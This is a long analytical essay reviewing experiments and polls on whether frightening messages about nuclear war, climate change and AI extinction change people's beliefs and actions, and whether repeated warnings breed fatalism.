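Powell points out that the remedy was badly matched to the danger. Almost anyone could write two letters, so self-efficacy was high, but readers had little reason to think the letters would work. They might reasonably have felt more powerless when a famous scientist's best advice was to write to two men who already knew about nuclear weapons. Sagan's defenders could answer that he was trying to reach millions of readers, and that leaders sometimes respond to millions of letters.

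Experiments in the 1960s had tested messages about a more concrete remedy, fallout shelters. One of them, by a different Powell, was the 1965 comparison of danger to the listener, the family and the nation, which also included a group that received no message. According to Matrai (1982), in *The Effects of Two Levels of Fear Appeal on Attitude*, the messages argued for building shelters nationwide. The experimenter expected a very frightening message to work best when it described danger to the family, and a milder one when it described danger to the listener.

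The results supported only the first prediction. The experiment didn't fairly test the second, because the "high fear" message about danger to the listener frightened people no more than the "low fear" one did. Matrai suggests that any message about nuclear attack was frightening in the 1960s, so the experiment compared two high levels of fear. The apparent harm from the stronger message about danger to the listener is therefore weak evidence about the effects of fear. Researchers who test warnings of human extinction could have the same problem, since even a mild warning has to mention that everyone might die.

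*The Use Of Fear Appeals* summarizes a second shelter experiment, which Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller ran in 1965. Ninety members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan, heard a taped interview in favor of community shelters. In the frightening version, 13 statements described injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. Some groups heard that the speaker was a professor of nuclear research, and others that he was a high school student who had researched the subject for a term paper.

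The frightening version changed attitudes more than the mild one when the speaker was a professor, but the two did equally well when he was a student, perhaps because the frightening one didn't make people significantly more anxious. Boster and Mongeau doubted whether credibility matters, so the professor's advantage may not be reliable.

Both shelter experiments found that a frightening message about nuclear war could persuade people, at least when it described danger to their families and proposed something specific. The experiments were small and measured opinions about shelters shortly after people heard the message, but they count against the idea that nuclear war is too terrible for a fear appeal to work. *The Day After* proposed nothing specific, and its viewers' opinions on policy did not change.

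### The effect on Reagan

Surveys of the public can miss a film's effect on the few people who control nuclear weapons. Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David in October 1983, more than a month before it aired. He wrote in his diary that day that it "left me greatly depressed", and he repeated those words in his memoirs.

In *The Day After*, an article for Military History Now, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that fall, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". This is plausible, since Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983 and in 1987 signed a treaty with it that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. Craig isn't a neutral judge, because he has written a book that credits the film with helping to end the Cold War, but the article claims only that the film was one of several influences.

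The effect of ABC's film *The Day After* on Reagan is hard to separate from that of other events around the same time. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for a nuclear attack. Reagan also received a military briefing on how the United States would fight a nuclear war, which disturbed him. Any of these could have frightened him even if he had never seen the film.

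Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy. It left Reagan more convinced that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he decided to respond by strengthening deterrence. He ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a shield against missiles, and kept insisting on placing new missiles in Europe. Freeze campaigners had hoped the film would frighten people into wanting fewer weapons. It frightened Reagan, who could have ordered a freeze, but he already had a different remedy in mind.

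## What frightening climate messages change

Climate change threatens everyone and no single person can stop it, so it is a better comparison for AI extinction than lung cancer is. The effects of climate messages are also easier to study than those of a film on national television. Researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to read either a frightening message about the climate or something else, then measured what they believed, which policies they supported, what they would share and how much effort or money they gave. The effects differ across these measures. In the largest experiment, a frightening message made people much more willing to share climate information but appeared to make them do less work to plant trees.

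### Where the advice against fear comes from

Much of the advice against frightening people about the climate goes back to *Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009), which has more than 1,200 citations. It concluded that frightening images attract attention but that "fear is generally an ineffective tool for motivating genuine personal engagement".

*Climate change communication* (Connor, 2014) describes a study in which ten young mothers, ten young professionals and ten high-school students each ranked a set of pictures twice, first by how personally important the pictures made climate change seem and then by how able they made the person feel to do something about it. Pictures of starving children, floods in Bangladesh and dried-up lakes tended to rank high for importance but low for ability. A thermostat, a cyclist and a house with solar panels ranked high for ability and in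 the middle for importance, and only wind turbines ranked well on both.

Connor points out that rankings don't show how large the differences were. If every picture made people feel more able to act, the solar panels by ten points and the flood by two, the flood would still come last. With 30 people, no comparison group and no measure of action, the study could neither find a boomerang effect nor rule one out. It showed that the pictures people find most important may not be the ones that make them feel capable, which was worth testing in an experiment.

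*Engaging with Climate Change Imagery* (O'Neill, 2017) reports that later ranking studies found the same pattern in six broadly similar countries. But Hart and Feldman found no such effect when they showed invented news stories to a large American sample in 2016. Adding a picture of a flood changed neither how important people thought the issue was nor how able they felt to act. O'Neill suggests that the difference in methods may explain the conflict. If so, the experiment is better evidence of how a picture affects people, while the rankings show how people compare pictures.

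O'Neill also mentions a study of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change abruptly causes an ice age. Viewers became more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. This fits Higbee's theory, which predicts that a very frightening message will make harm seem both worse and less believable. A film about AI killing everyone could have the same problem.

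The argument intensified in 2017, when the journalist David Wallace-Wells published a magazine article about the worst that climate change could do. The climate scientist Michael Mann and two coauthors replied in *The Washington Post* that "fear does not motivate". Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017), in *Reassessing emotion in climate change communication*, examined the evidence for advice against using fear and found that people mostly cited two articles, the 2009 one by O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole and a report of a large survey. The survey correlated people's emotions with their views on policy, so it can't show what happens when a message frightens someone.

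The case for hopeful messages was no stronger. Chapman and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that optimism about the climate can lower people's motivation to cut emissions. Similarly, Connor describes a result in which people who imagined an ideal solution to a medicine shortage in Sierra Leone were less willing to donate $25 than people who hadn't, though just as willing to donate $1.

### A frightening message in 63 countries

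Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, and another told participants that 99 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

The most relevant intervention here used gloomy text and pictures to try to cause negative emotions. Participants read that if they worried only about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The wording closely follows Wallace-Wells's article, so this was nearly a direct test of the kind of writing Mann had objected to.

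A control group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations* instead, so the experiment could detect a boomerang effect.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how accurate they found statements such as "Climate change poses a serious threat to humanity", and how much they supported nine policies, including carbon taxes and better public transport. None of the interventions clearly lowered the average on either measure. The most successful raised belief by 2.3 points and policy support by 2.6, so the frightening message had average effects between about zero and those small gains. Belief already averaged about 86, which left little room for it to rise.

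The effect on sharing was much larger. Researchers asked participants whether they would post on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. The frightening message raised the proportion who said yes by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other intervention. Under the model, the true effect had a 94 percent chance of being between 9.8 and 14.6 points. If about half of the control group was willing to share, this corresponds to a d of about 0.27, close to the average of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals.

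Some of that increase probably didn't come from fear, since the other interventions generally increased sharing too. Reading almost anything about the climate may make people more willing to post about it than reading Dickens does. Sharing a post is also easy to agree to because it takes a few seconds.

### What happened among doubters

Average support for climate policies hid a difference between believers and doubters. Among people whose initial belief in climate change ranged from very low to moderate (up to about 65 out of 100), the frightening message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, compared with similar people who had read Dickens. This boomerang effect resembles the one Hart and Nisbet found among Republicans, but comes from a far larger experiment.

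There are two reasons for caution. Vlasceanu and colleagues didn't measure participants' beliefs before the message, so they estimated them from answers given afterwards. If the message changed someone's beliefs, the estimate for that person could be wrong. The team also examined 11 interventions and four outcomes across the whole range of belief, which makes it more likely that a reversal would appear somewhere by chance.

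The frightening message made doubters more willing to share the post but seemed to make them less supportive of policy. Both effects are hard to explain if doubters simply dismissed the message or became angry at it. Perhaps it worried them enough to share a tip about food but not enough to accept a carbon tax, and its gloomy tone put them off the people proposing one. This is a guess, since the experiment wasn't designed to explain the difference.

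### Planting trees by searching for numbers

The fourth outcome was a task that took real effort. Participants saw pages of 60 numbers and had to find every number with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. For each completed page, the researchers paid an organization to plant a tree. People could do up to eight pages and stop whenever they liked.

None of the interventions led people to plant more trees than the control group, who read Dickens. Four of them, including the frightening message, appeared to reduce planting.

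But the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest. People given the frightening message had to rate their emotions, read the text, look at the pictures and rate their emotions again, while people in the control group could move on after ten seconds. Someone who had set aside 15 minutes for a survey would have had less time left for the numbers, whether or not they were afraid. Separating fear from fatigue would require giving the control group an equally long and tedious task about something else.

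Vlasceanu and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting for the time people spent on each intervention. After the adjustment, some interventions still reduced tree planting, while five, not including the frightening message, now increased it. The team treated this analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the message. It compares people who spent the same time on exercises of different lengths, so someone who is probably rushing through a five-minute exercise in two minutes is compared with someone who is probably being careful by spending two minutes on a one-minute exercise.

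The task was also better at detecting harm than benefit. About 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages, and a message could not increase the number of pages completed by people who would have finished them all without it.

If the frightening message did discourage people from planting trees, one possible reason is that a few trees seem pointless against such a huge problem. Another is that people who had just agreed to share a post felt they had done enough. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt the second explanation because, in every group, people who were willing to share also planted more trees. This is only weak evidence against it, because people who care about the climate tend to do more of both, so the correlation could be positive even if sharing led each person to plant slightly fewer trees.

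Members of the team have described the result in different ways. In an article for Resilience, they imagine someone who decides we are all doomed, posts catastrophic memes, buys a Hummer and stays on the couch on election day, and they write that "this is pretty much what we found". The increase in sharing is consistent with this description, but the experiment didn't measure driving or voting, and the length of the survey may explain the drop in planting. Their article for Scientific American is closer to the evidence, saying that doom and gloom can lead to action if it reaches the right people at the right time.

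In a related study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the American results. The academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would work.

### A donation experiment with its plan fixed in advance

Palosaari, Herne and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of fear on donations to climate change mitigation*, asked whether fear makes people give money. They showed 1,517 Americans either four threatening climate pictures or four neutral ones. People who saw the threatening pictures wrote about the climate risk they found most threatening, while the others wrote about the climate topic they knew most about.

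Half of each group then saw a picture of a solar panel and read that donating about 12 cents to the Coalition for Rainforest Nations would prevent a ton of greenhouse gas emissions, so about $2 would offset an average American's emissions for a year. Finally, everyone received a real $2 and chose to give the coalition nothing, $1 or the full amount, keeping the rest.

| What people saw | Average fear (0 to 6) | Average donation |
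|---|---|---|
| Neutral pictures | 4.02 | $1.20 |
| Threatening pictures | 4.23 | $1.21 |
| Neutral pictures and efficacy information | 3.91 | $1.23 |
| Threatening pictures and efficacy information | 4.12 | $1.28 |

The threatening pictures made people more afraid, and the efficacy information made them think that offsetting emissions would be easier. Neither had a detectable effect on donations. Combining the two did slightly better than the other conditions, as Witte would predict, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

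This was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before the researchers collected data, and agreed in principle to publish whatever they found. That protects against publication bias and makes it harder for researchers to play down an outcome that didn't change. For example, a 2001 Dutch experiment recorded whether people ordered an energy-saving light bulb after a frightening message about the greenhouse effect. The published article didn't clearly report the result, and Palosaari and colleagues suspect the message had no significant effect.

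Vlasceanu and colleagues also registered their analysis in advance, but changed their main statistical models because the data didn't fit the original models' assumptions. They published both sets of results, which were similar, so the change didn't produce the findings.

### How much the null result rules out

The donation experiment had at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.20, so it is good evidence against a large effect. It is weaker evidence about fear, because the threatening pictures hardly frightened anyone more than the neutral ones did. Average fear rose by about 0.21 points, or 0.13 standard deviations. In the experiments where Tannenbaum and colleagues could check, fear appeals raised fear by a full standard deviation and had an average effect on persuasion of about 0.29. If persuasion rises in proportion to fear, then the expected effect here would be:

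0.13 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04

The threatening pictures raised average donations by about three cents, also a d of about 0.04. The match with the meta-analysis is partly luck, because the experiment couldn't measure such a small effect precisely, but the two results don't conflict. The experiment shows that making people slightly more worried about something that already worries them won't raise much money.

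The neutral group also spent several minutes thinking about climate change. In a 2021 experiment by Trisha Shrum, people who wrote about climate risks donated more than people who wrote about their daily tasks. Palosaari and colleagues suggest that thinking about the subject may be enough to increase donations, and that frightening details add little. If so, a frightening warning might still be better than silence, but a calm one could work just as well.

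People who were more afraid donated more (a correlation of .34), whichever pictures they saw. This is probably because people who care about the climate are both more afraid and more generous, so the correlation is weak evidence that fear raises donations.

The experiment wasn't a full test of Witte's model either. The efficacy information convinced people that offsetting emissions was easier, but not that it would do more to slow climate change. It raised self-efficacy but not response efficacy, and Bigsby and Albarracín found that information about response efficacy is the kind that seems to help.

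The efficacy information, which Witte thought would prevent defensiveness, also made people feel slightly more that the study was trying to pressure or manipulate them. Their average rating rose from 0.75 to about 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The threatening pictures had no such effect, and neither the pictures nor the efficacy information made people noticeably angrier.

Palosaari and colleagues had expected fear to work less well on Republicans, perhaps even to backfire, but found no difference between Republicans and everyone else. But only about 230 participants called themselves Republicans, and judging by the published standard error, the experiment could have missed a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

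### Does more doom cause more resistance?

In *Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective*, De Graaf, Bal and colleagues (2024) tested directly for resistance in two experiments, with 154 and 368 people, that compared very threatening climate messages with less threatening ones. The versions didn't differ in their effects on people's motivation, intentions or acceptance of climate policies. They also didn't differ on any of five unwanted responses: skepticism, reactance, avoidance, rationalization and denial of guilt.

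If each experiment divided its participants evenly between two versions, the first had an 80 percent chance of detecting a d of 0.45 and the second a d of 0.29. Both could easily have missed a small benefit or backlash. Neither included a group that read nothing, so they can't show whether the messages worked better or worse than no message. But if messages of doom regularly made people deny the problem or resent the messenger, at least one of those five measures should have shown a sign of it.

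De Graaf and colleagues suggest that people have heard so many dire climate messages that one more makes no difference. People have heard far less about AI extinction, so a first frightening warning about it might have a larger effect, in either direction.

Other experiments also suggest that the amount of threat doesn't cause the resistance. Bilfinger and colleagues found more reactance to appeals in articles for individuals rather than governments to act, and no sign that fear made this worse. In a 2016 dissertation that Palosaari and colleagues summarize, Scharks gave 1,083 people threatening climate information, neutral climate information or an advertisement for paint. Both kinds of climate information provoked more reactance than the advertisement. Some people apparently dislike hearing about the climate at all, and a campaigner could mistake this for a reaction to fear.

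The format of a warning may also matter. *Reconsidering the Effectiveness of Fear Appeals* tested a frightening climate message on 236 people in China, presenting it either as an ordinary post or as a conversation between two social media users. The conversation provoked less reactance and led to stronger intentions to act, perhaps because readers felt they were overhearing advice rather than receiving it.

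Concrete advice seems to help frightening messages when studies measure only intentions. In *Climate change or catastrophe* (2024), 241 people read an invented interview with a climate scientist who used either frightening or calm language and gave either concrete or abstract recommendations. Frightening language with concrete advice strengthened people's intentions and didn't damage the scientist's credibility. Palosaari and colleagues also gave people something specific to do, but found no increase in real donations. The experiments differ in many ways, including that donating costs people money.

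Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether climate messages should end hopefully or pessimistically. Feinberg and Willer's small study favored hopeful endings, while Reynolds (2020), in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*, reports on newer research in which pessimistic endings seemed to engage people more. Troy (2025), in *Can you picture it*, found both benefits and risks in positive pictures of the climate future. Readers could argue against a hopeful message too, and their responses depended partly on whether they already believed that governments and ordinary people could solve the problem. A hopeful ending is therefore not a safe substitute for a frightening one, because someone who thinks governments are useless may find the hopeful version harder to believe.

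### Which outcomes fear affected

These experiments mostly tested private or very easy actions, while a campaign for an AI treaty needs people to pressure governments. *Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, notes that few studies have used Witte's model to motivate collective actions such as protests and petitions. A person who won't search for numbers to get a tree planted might still sign a petition.

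The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the threat of extinction affects people differently from other shared dangers, because most people who accept climate change don't expect it to kill everyone. The weak effects on demanding actions do fit the small average effect that Bigsby and Albarracín found for environmental and social topics.

| Outcome | Effect of more frightening messages | What it implies |
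|---|---|---|
| Willingness to share | Increase, even among doubters | Supports the view that fear works, at least for easy actions |
| Belief and average policy support | Little or no change | Counts against a general backfire, and against a large benefit |
| Policy support among doubters | Apparent decrease | Suggests that fear can backfire with some audiences |
| Donations | No detectable change, with or without efficacy information | Gives Witte's model no support, but didn't test it fully |
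| Tree planting | Apparent decrease | Would fit fear control, if the length of the message doesn't explain it |
| Reactance | No detectable change | Fits the view that people resist pressure rather than fear |

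## Whether repeated warnings breed fatalism

Experiments that give people a single message can't show how years of warnings affect them. Someone who dismisses one frightening article might still give up after reading hundreds. According to Troy, researchers are still debating whether constant fear keeps motivating people or eventually overwhelms them.

### What the fatalism claim says

People who say that repeated warnings breed fatalism are making three claims: that the warnings make people more convinced of the danger, that they make people less convinced anyone can prevent it, and that this loss of confidence is large enough that people end up doing less.

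Rogers's multiplication shows why the last part matters. Suppose someone gives a climate catastrophe a 40 percent chance, and thinks action has a 50 percent chance of preventing it. If severity is 1, their motivation is:

0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

After a year of warnings they put the danger at 60 percent and the chance of preventing it at 40 percent:

0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

They have become less hopeful and more motivated. Their motivation would drop below its starting level only if their confidence in prevention fell below a third. A similar loss of hope and gain in motivation may have followed *The Day After*, when people felt less able to prevent a nuclear war but intended to do more about it. So a survey showing that people feel hopeless doesn't show that warnings have made them passive.

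### The dispute over climate doom

The climate scientist Michael Mann warns against "doomerism", messages so bleak that they demoralize the public, because he expects people who feel helpless to stop acting. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie offers an alternative to such messages in *Not the End of the World*, which argues that today's generations could be the first to build a sustainable planet. David Wallace-Wells, whose 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth* is the best-known example of climate doom, defends alarm because he considers complacency a much bigger problem than despair.

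In the 63-country experiment, one bleak text increased sharing but reduced tree planting. *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, a Scientific American article by members of the research team, concludes from this result that both sides were right.

Part of the dispute is about which audience matters more. About a third of Americans aren't even somewhat worried about global warming, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026). That is roughly twice the share who think it is too late to act, so Wallace-Wells seems to be right that complacency is more common than fatalism. But alarm may not persuade complacent people, since the bleak text appeared to make doubters less supportive of climate policy.

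### How many people think it is too late

In November 2019, 12 percent of Americans agreed that it was already too late to do anything about global warming, according to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2019). In later rounds of the survey, the figure was 17 percent in April 2022 (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2022), 13 percent in October 2023 (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication) and 16 percent in May 2025 (*Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2025). Each survey has a margin of error of about three points. Fatalism has probably risen a little since 2019, but not steadily.

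The timing doesn't fit the idea that media warnings cause fatalism. The share of Americans who came across media coverage of global warming at least once a month fell from a peak of 57 percent in 2021–22 to 37 percent in May 2025, yet fatalism barely changed between April 2022 and May 2025. This is weak evidence, because people may stay fatalistic long after they start seeing less coverage.

Feeling hopeless is much more common than believing it is too late. In May 2025, 34 percent of Americans said they felt at least moderately hopeless about global warming, so at least 18 percent felt hopeless without agreeing that it was too late.

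Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In December 2025 only 9 percent of Americans thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change, according to YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful*. More people should agree with this than with the Yale statement, since someone can think the worst is unavoidable and still see a point in acting. But YouGov asked people to choose among several views, while the Yale researchers asked whether they agreed with a single pessimistic one, which may be easier to accept.

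In the same poll, 25 percent thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction. So at least 16 percent of Americans thought extinction was likely but didn't think it was too late to avoid the worst. This is encouraging for people who warn about AI, because it shows that people can take extinction seriously without becoming fatalists.

Fatalism is more common in some other countries. In early 2026, Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) asked 23,704 people in 31 countries whether they agreed that climate change was beyond our control and it was too late to do anything about it. On average, 25 percent agreed and 48 percent disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17 percent in Britain and Canada to 62 percent in India. Some who agreed may think that warming is natural, which needn't involve despair.

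Ipsos also found a falling sense of personal duty. In all 26 countries it surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, fewer people now say that individuals like them will fail future generations if they don't act. Ipsos attributes this partly to a growing sense of powerlessness. But 59 percent still want their country to do more, so some people may have decided that acting is the government's responsibility.

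The strongest evidence that fatalism is rising may be from Switzerland, where 29 percent think it is too late to do anything about climate change. Swissinfo's *Climate fatalism and disengagement in Switzerland are on the rise* (2026) quotes Marcus Burke, an Ipsos analyst, who sees "a worrying rise in climate fatalism" but also unusually high trust in the Swiss government's climate plan. Ipsos interviewed only 500 people there, and those who are fatalistic may not be the same people as those who trust the plan. People who do nothing because they think the government is handling the problem are complacent rather than fatalistic, and a warning might help them.

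### Doubting that people will act and doubting that they can

"We won't stop this" and "we can't stop this" sound alike, but they seem to go with opposite behavior. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study of Americans who believed that climate change was happening. The researchers distinguished four attitudes:

| Attitude | Example of a belief | Political engagement |
|---|---|---|
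| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | Higher |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | Lower |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to act | Higher |
| Fatalistic doubt | You can't fight Mother Nature | Lower |

Engagement here means supporting climate policies and being willing to take actions like signing petitions or contacting officials. Constructive hope was associated with greater willingness to act, especially among people who also had constructive doubts. People have a good reason to join in if they think we could succeed but probably won't unless more people help.

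Fatalistic doubt and false hope also tended to occur in the same people (r = .64). Many of these fatalists apparently believed that nature or God was in charge, and so saw little need to worry. Frightening articles are unlikely to have caused that belief. However, the data come from a single 2013 survey and can't show whether the attitudes caused the behavior.

More recent polling fits the distinction between "won't" and "can't". Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, report that the share of Democrats who expect the world's countries to do too little rose from 51 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2026. Yet 87 percent of Democrats say the federal government is doing too little, up from 80 percent in 2023, so they became more pessimistic without losing interest in action. The Trump administration had also withdrawn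 from climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions, which gave Democrats a reason for pessimism unrelated to frightening messages.

### Following the same people

The best-known evidence that climate change is distressing young people is a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, which *Hope and Fear* summarizes. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried, 75 percent said the future was frightening, 45 percent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 39 percent were hesitant to have children. Respondents who were more distressed also tended to think their governments were responding badly. The survey can't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of heat waves or of watching governments fail to act.

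Panel studies, which question the same people several times, can test part of the fatalism claim by showing whether people who become more despairing than usual then do less than usual. *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) followed 871 people over six months in 2020, after severe bushfires in Australia. It found little sign that people intended to do less after their despair about climate politics rose. The data fit the opposite order better, with people feeling more despair after they had taken part in climate action. Activism may cause despair, perhaps because activists keep seeing their efforts fail.

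In *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?*, McLean (2024) surveyed 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand every month for five months. People who became more anxious about the climate didn't do significantly more or less for the environment the following month. Few of them were very anxious to begin with, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of severe anxiety.

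Saalwirth (2026), in *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness*, also found in two surveys of German adults that hopeless people did about as much for the environment as others, though they were less satisfied with their lives. Worried people did more for the environment. Saalwirth surveyed each person only once, so it isn't clear whether these feelings came before or after the differences in behaviour and life satisfaction.

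Warnings might therefore make people unhappy without making them passive. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 Australians aged about 20 for a year. Those with more climate distress became more depressed and stressed, but they didn't become more anxious in general or sleep worse. An unmeasured factor could have caused both the distress and the depression. This possible harm should still matter to campaigners, even if frightened people keep signing petitions.

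None of these panel studies measured how many warnings people had heard, so they leave open whether warnings cause despair. They test whether despair or anxiety reduces action, and mostly suggest that it doesn't, at least over a few months.

### Emotions in 63 countries

*Emotional reactions to climate change predict climate-friendly outcomes in 63 countries* analyses the 5,167 people who read the bleak text in the 63-country experiment. They rated eight emotions before and after reading. Hope and indifference fell, while anger, anxiety, depression, fear and guilt rose. People with more of these negative emotions believed more in climate change, supported more climate policies, were more willing to share a post and did more of the tree-planting task. Indifference was more strongly associated with worse outcomes than helplessness was.

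This looks like good news for alarm, but everyone in the analysis had read the same text. It can't show how they would have behaved without it. An invented example shows how misleading the pattern could be:

| | Trees planted without the text | Trees planted after the text | Upset by the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who care about the climate | 6 | 5 | Very |
| People who don't | 3 | 2 | Slightly |

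In this example, reading the text reduces planting by one tree per person. A researcher who looked only at people who had read it would find that the most upset people planted the most trees, and might conclude that being upset makes people plant more. Something similar may have happened in the real experiment, where the text appeared to reduce planting compared with a passage from Dickens. The researchers measured the outcomes only after people had read the text, so they couldn't check who had cared about the climate beforehand.

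### Are people fatalistic about AI?

Surveys have asked much more about whether people want to restrain AI than about whether they think anyone can. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that two thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. The advocacy group Public Citizen reports that 64 percent in the same survey wanted an immediate pause until developers could show it was safe. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

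These numbers don't rule out fatalism, since someone can want an off switch and still be sure that no company will ever build one. Similarly, most Americans in the 1980s supported a nuclear freeze while doubting that citizens could prevent a war.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more informative because it surveyed the same 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centers in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance. If the public were becoming fatalistic about AI, opposition to data centers would probably not have grown. But people may oppose data centers because of electricity bills, and the survey had no question about whether the public could change how AI develops.

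Only one small study measured views immediately before and after people heard about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled 89 people at a Harvard event. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they agreed more strongly that it should be a global priority. If they had become fatalistic, we might expect them to see less point in prioritizing it. But they had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and a single evening can't show how people respond to warnings repeated over a year.

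Most evidence on whether fear of extinction changes how people save, study or plan their careers is still anecdotal. Journalists have described people who stopped saving for retirement or left university because they expected AI to end the world. These stories can't show how common such choices are, or whether the people would have made them anyway. Some of the students left to work on AI safety, which is an attempt to prevent the outcome rather than a sign of fatalism.

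The closest measurements concern climate change. In YouGov's poll, 15 percent of Americans, and 26 percent of those under 30, said it had made them reconsider decisions about having children. These are self-reports, and the poll didn't measure any effect on how many children people have. Researchers would need to be just as careful with someone who blames AI for having no savings.

### A study that could settle it

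Researchers could send volunteers a message every week for a year, randomly assigning each person to frightening messages about AI, calm messages with the same facts, or messages about something else. Every three months they would measure how likely people thought a catastrophe was, whether they thought the public could help prevent it, and what they had done about it. They would also track depression, and stop the messages for anyone whose depression worsened.

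To detect a small effect (d = 0.10) even if 30 percent of participants dropped out, the researchers would need to start with about 2,240 people per group, or 6,700 in all. They would also have to keep surveying people who stopped reading the messages, because those people might be the ones who had become fatalistic.

The fatalism claim would be right if the frightening messages increased belief in the danger, reduced confidence that anyone could prevent it, and led people to do less than those who got unrelated messages. If confidence fell but people did no less, Mann would be right that the messages discourage people but wrong that this discouragement reduces action.

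A separate test should vary whether people hear that failure is inevitable. *Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a climate experiment in which one group reads that human evolution has left us badly equipped to deal with distant threats, another reads about successful climate campaigns, and a control group reads something unrelated. An AI version could compare "this could kill everyone" with "nobody can stop this", since campaigners can say the first without adding the second.

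## What experiments on AI extinction warnings have found

A few researchers have tested warnings that AI could kill everyone, using news stories, specially written articles, a public lecture and focus groups. The warnings usually made people think extinction was more likely, and none of the audiences became less worried on average. But most of these studies had no comparison group, and they provide almost no evidence about what people did afterwards.

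### How worried people already are

A warning can't do much to raise concern among people who are already at the top of the scale, which researchers call a ceiling effect. Many Americans were already worried by the autumn of 2026. In late September, AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, polled 2,140 adults. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

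Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38 percent were very concerned. In another September poll, about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But when YouGov asked earlier in the year about "a technology" ending the human race, rather than AI specifically, only 41 percent were concerned.

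Fewer people name AI as an extinction risk without a prompt. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, surveys roughly 300 Americans, asking them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Otto, writing for the group, reports that the share naming AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. Otto considers the method rough and trusts the upward trend more than the exact figure.

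A warning could still make many more people think of AI, or turn mild concern into strong concern. It could do much less to increase support for regulation in general, because 91 percent of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll already thought guardrails were important. If a warning won over a fifth of the rest, support would rise to about 93 percent. An experiment would need about 3,600 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

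Questions about stricter measures leave more room for support to rise. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety rules, 38 percent did. Someone comparing two polls could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a warning.

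Old surveys are a poor guide to how much further fear of AI can rise. Hedrih's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026) describes a study in which most participants disagreed with statements like "I worry that AI will take over the world". The article came out in March 2026, but the 402 participants had answered in June 2023. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). In Britain, King's College London found in April 2026 that 41 percent of people were afraid of AI and only 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity.

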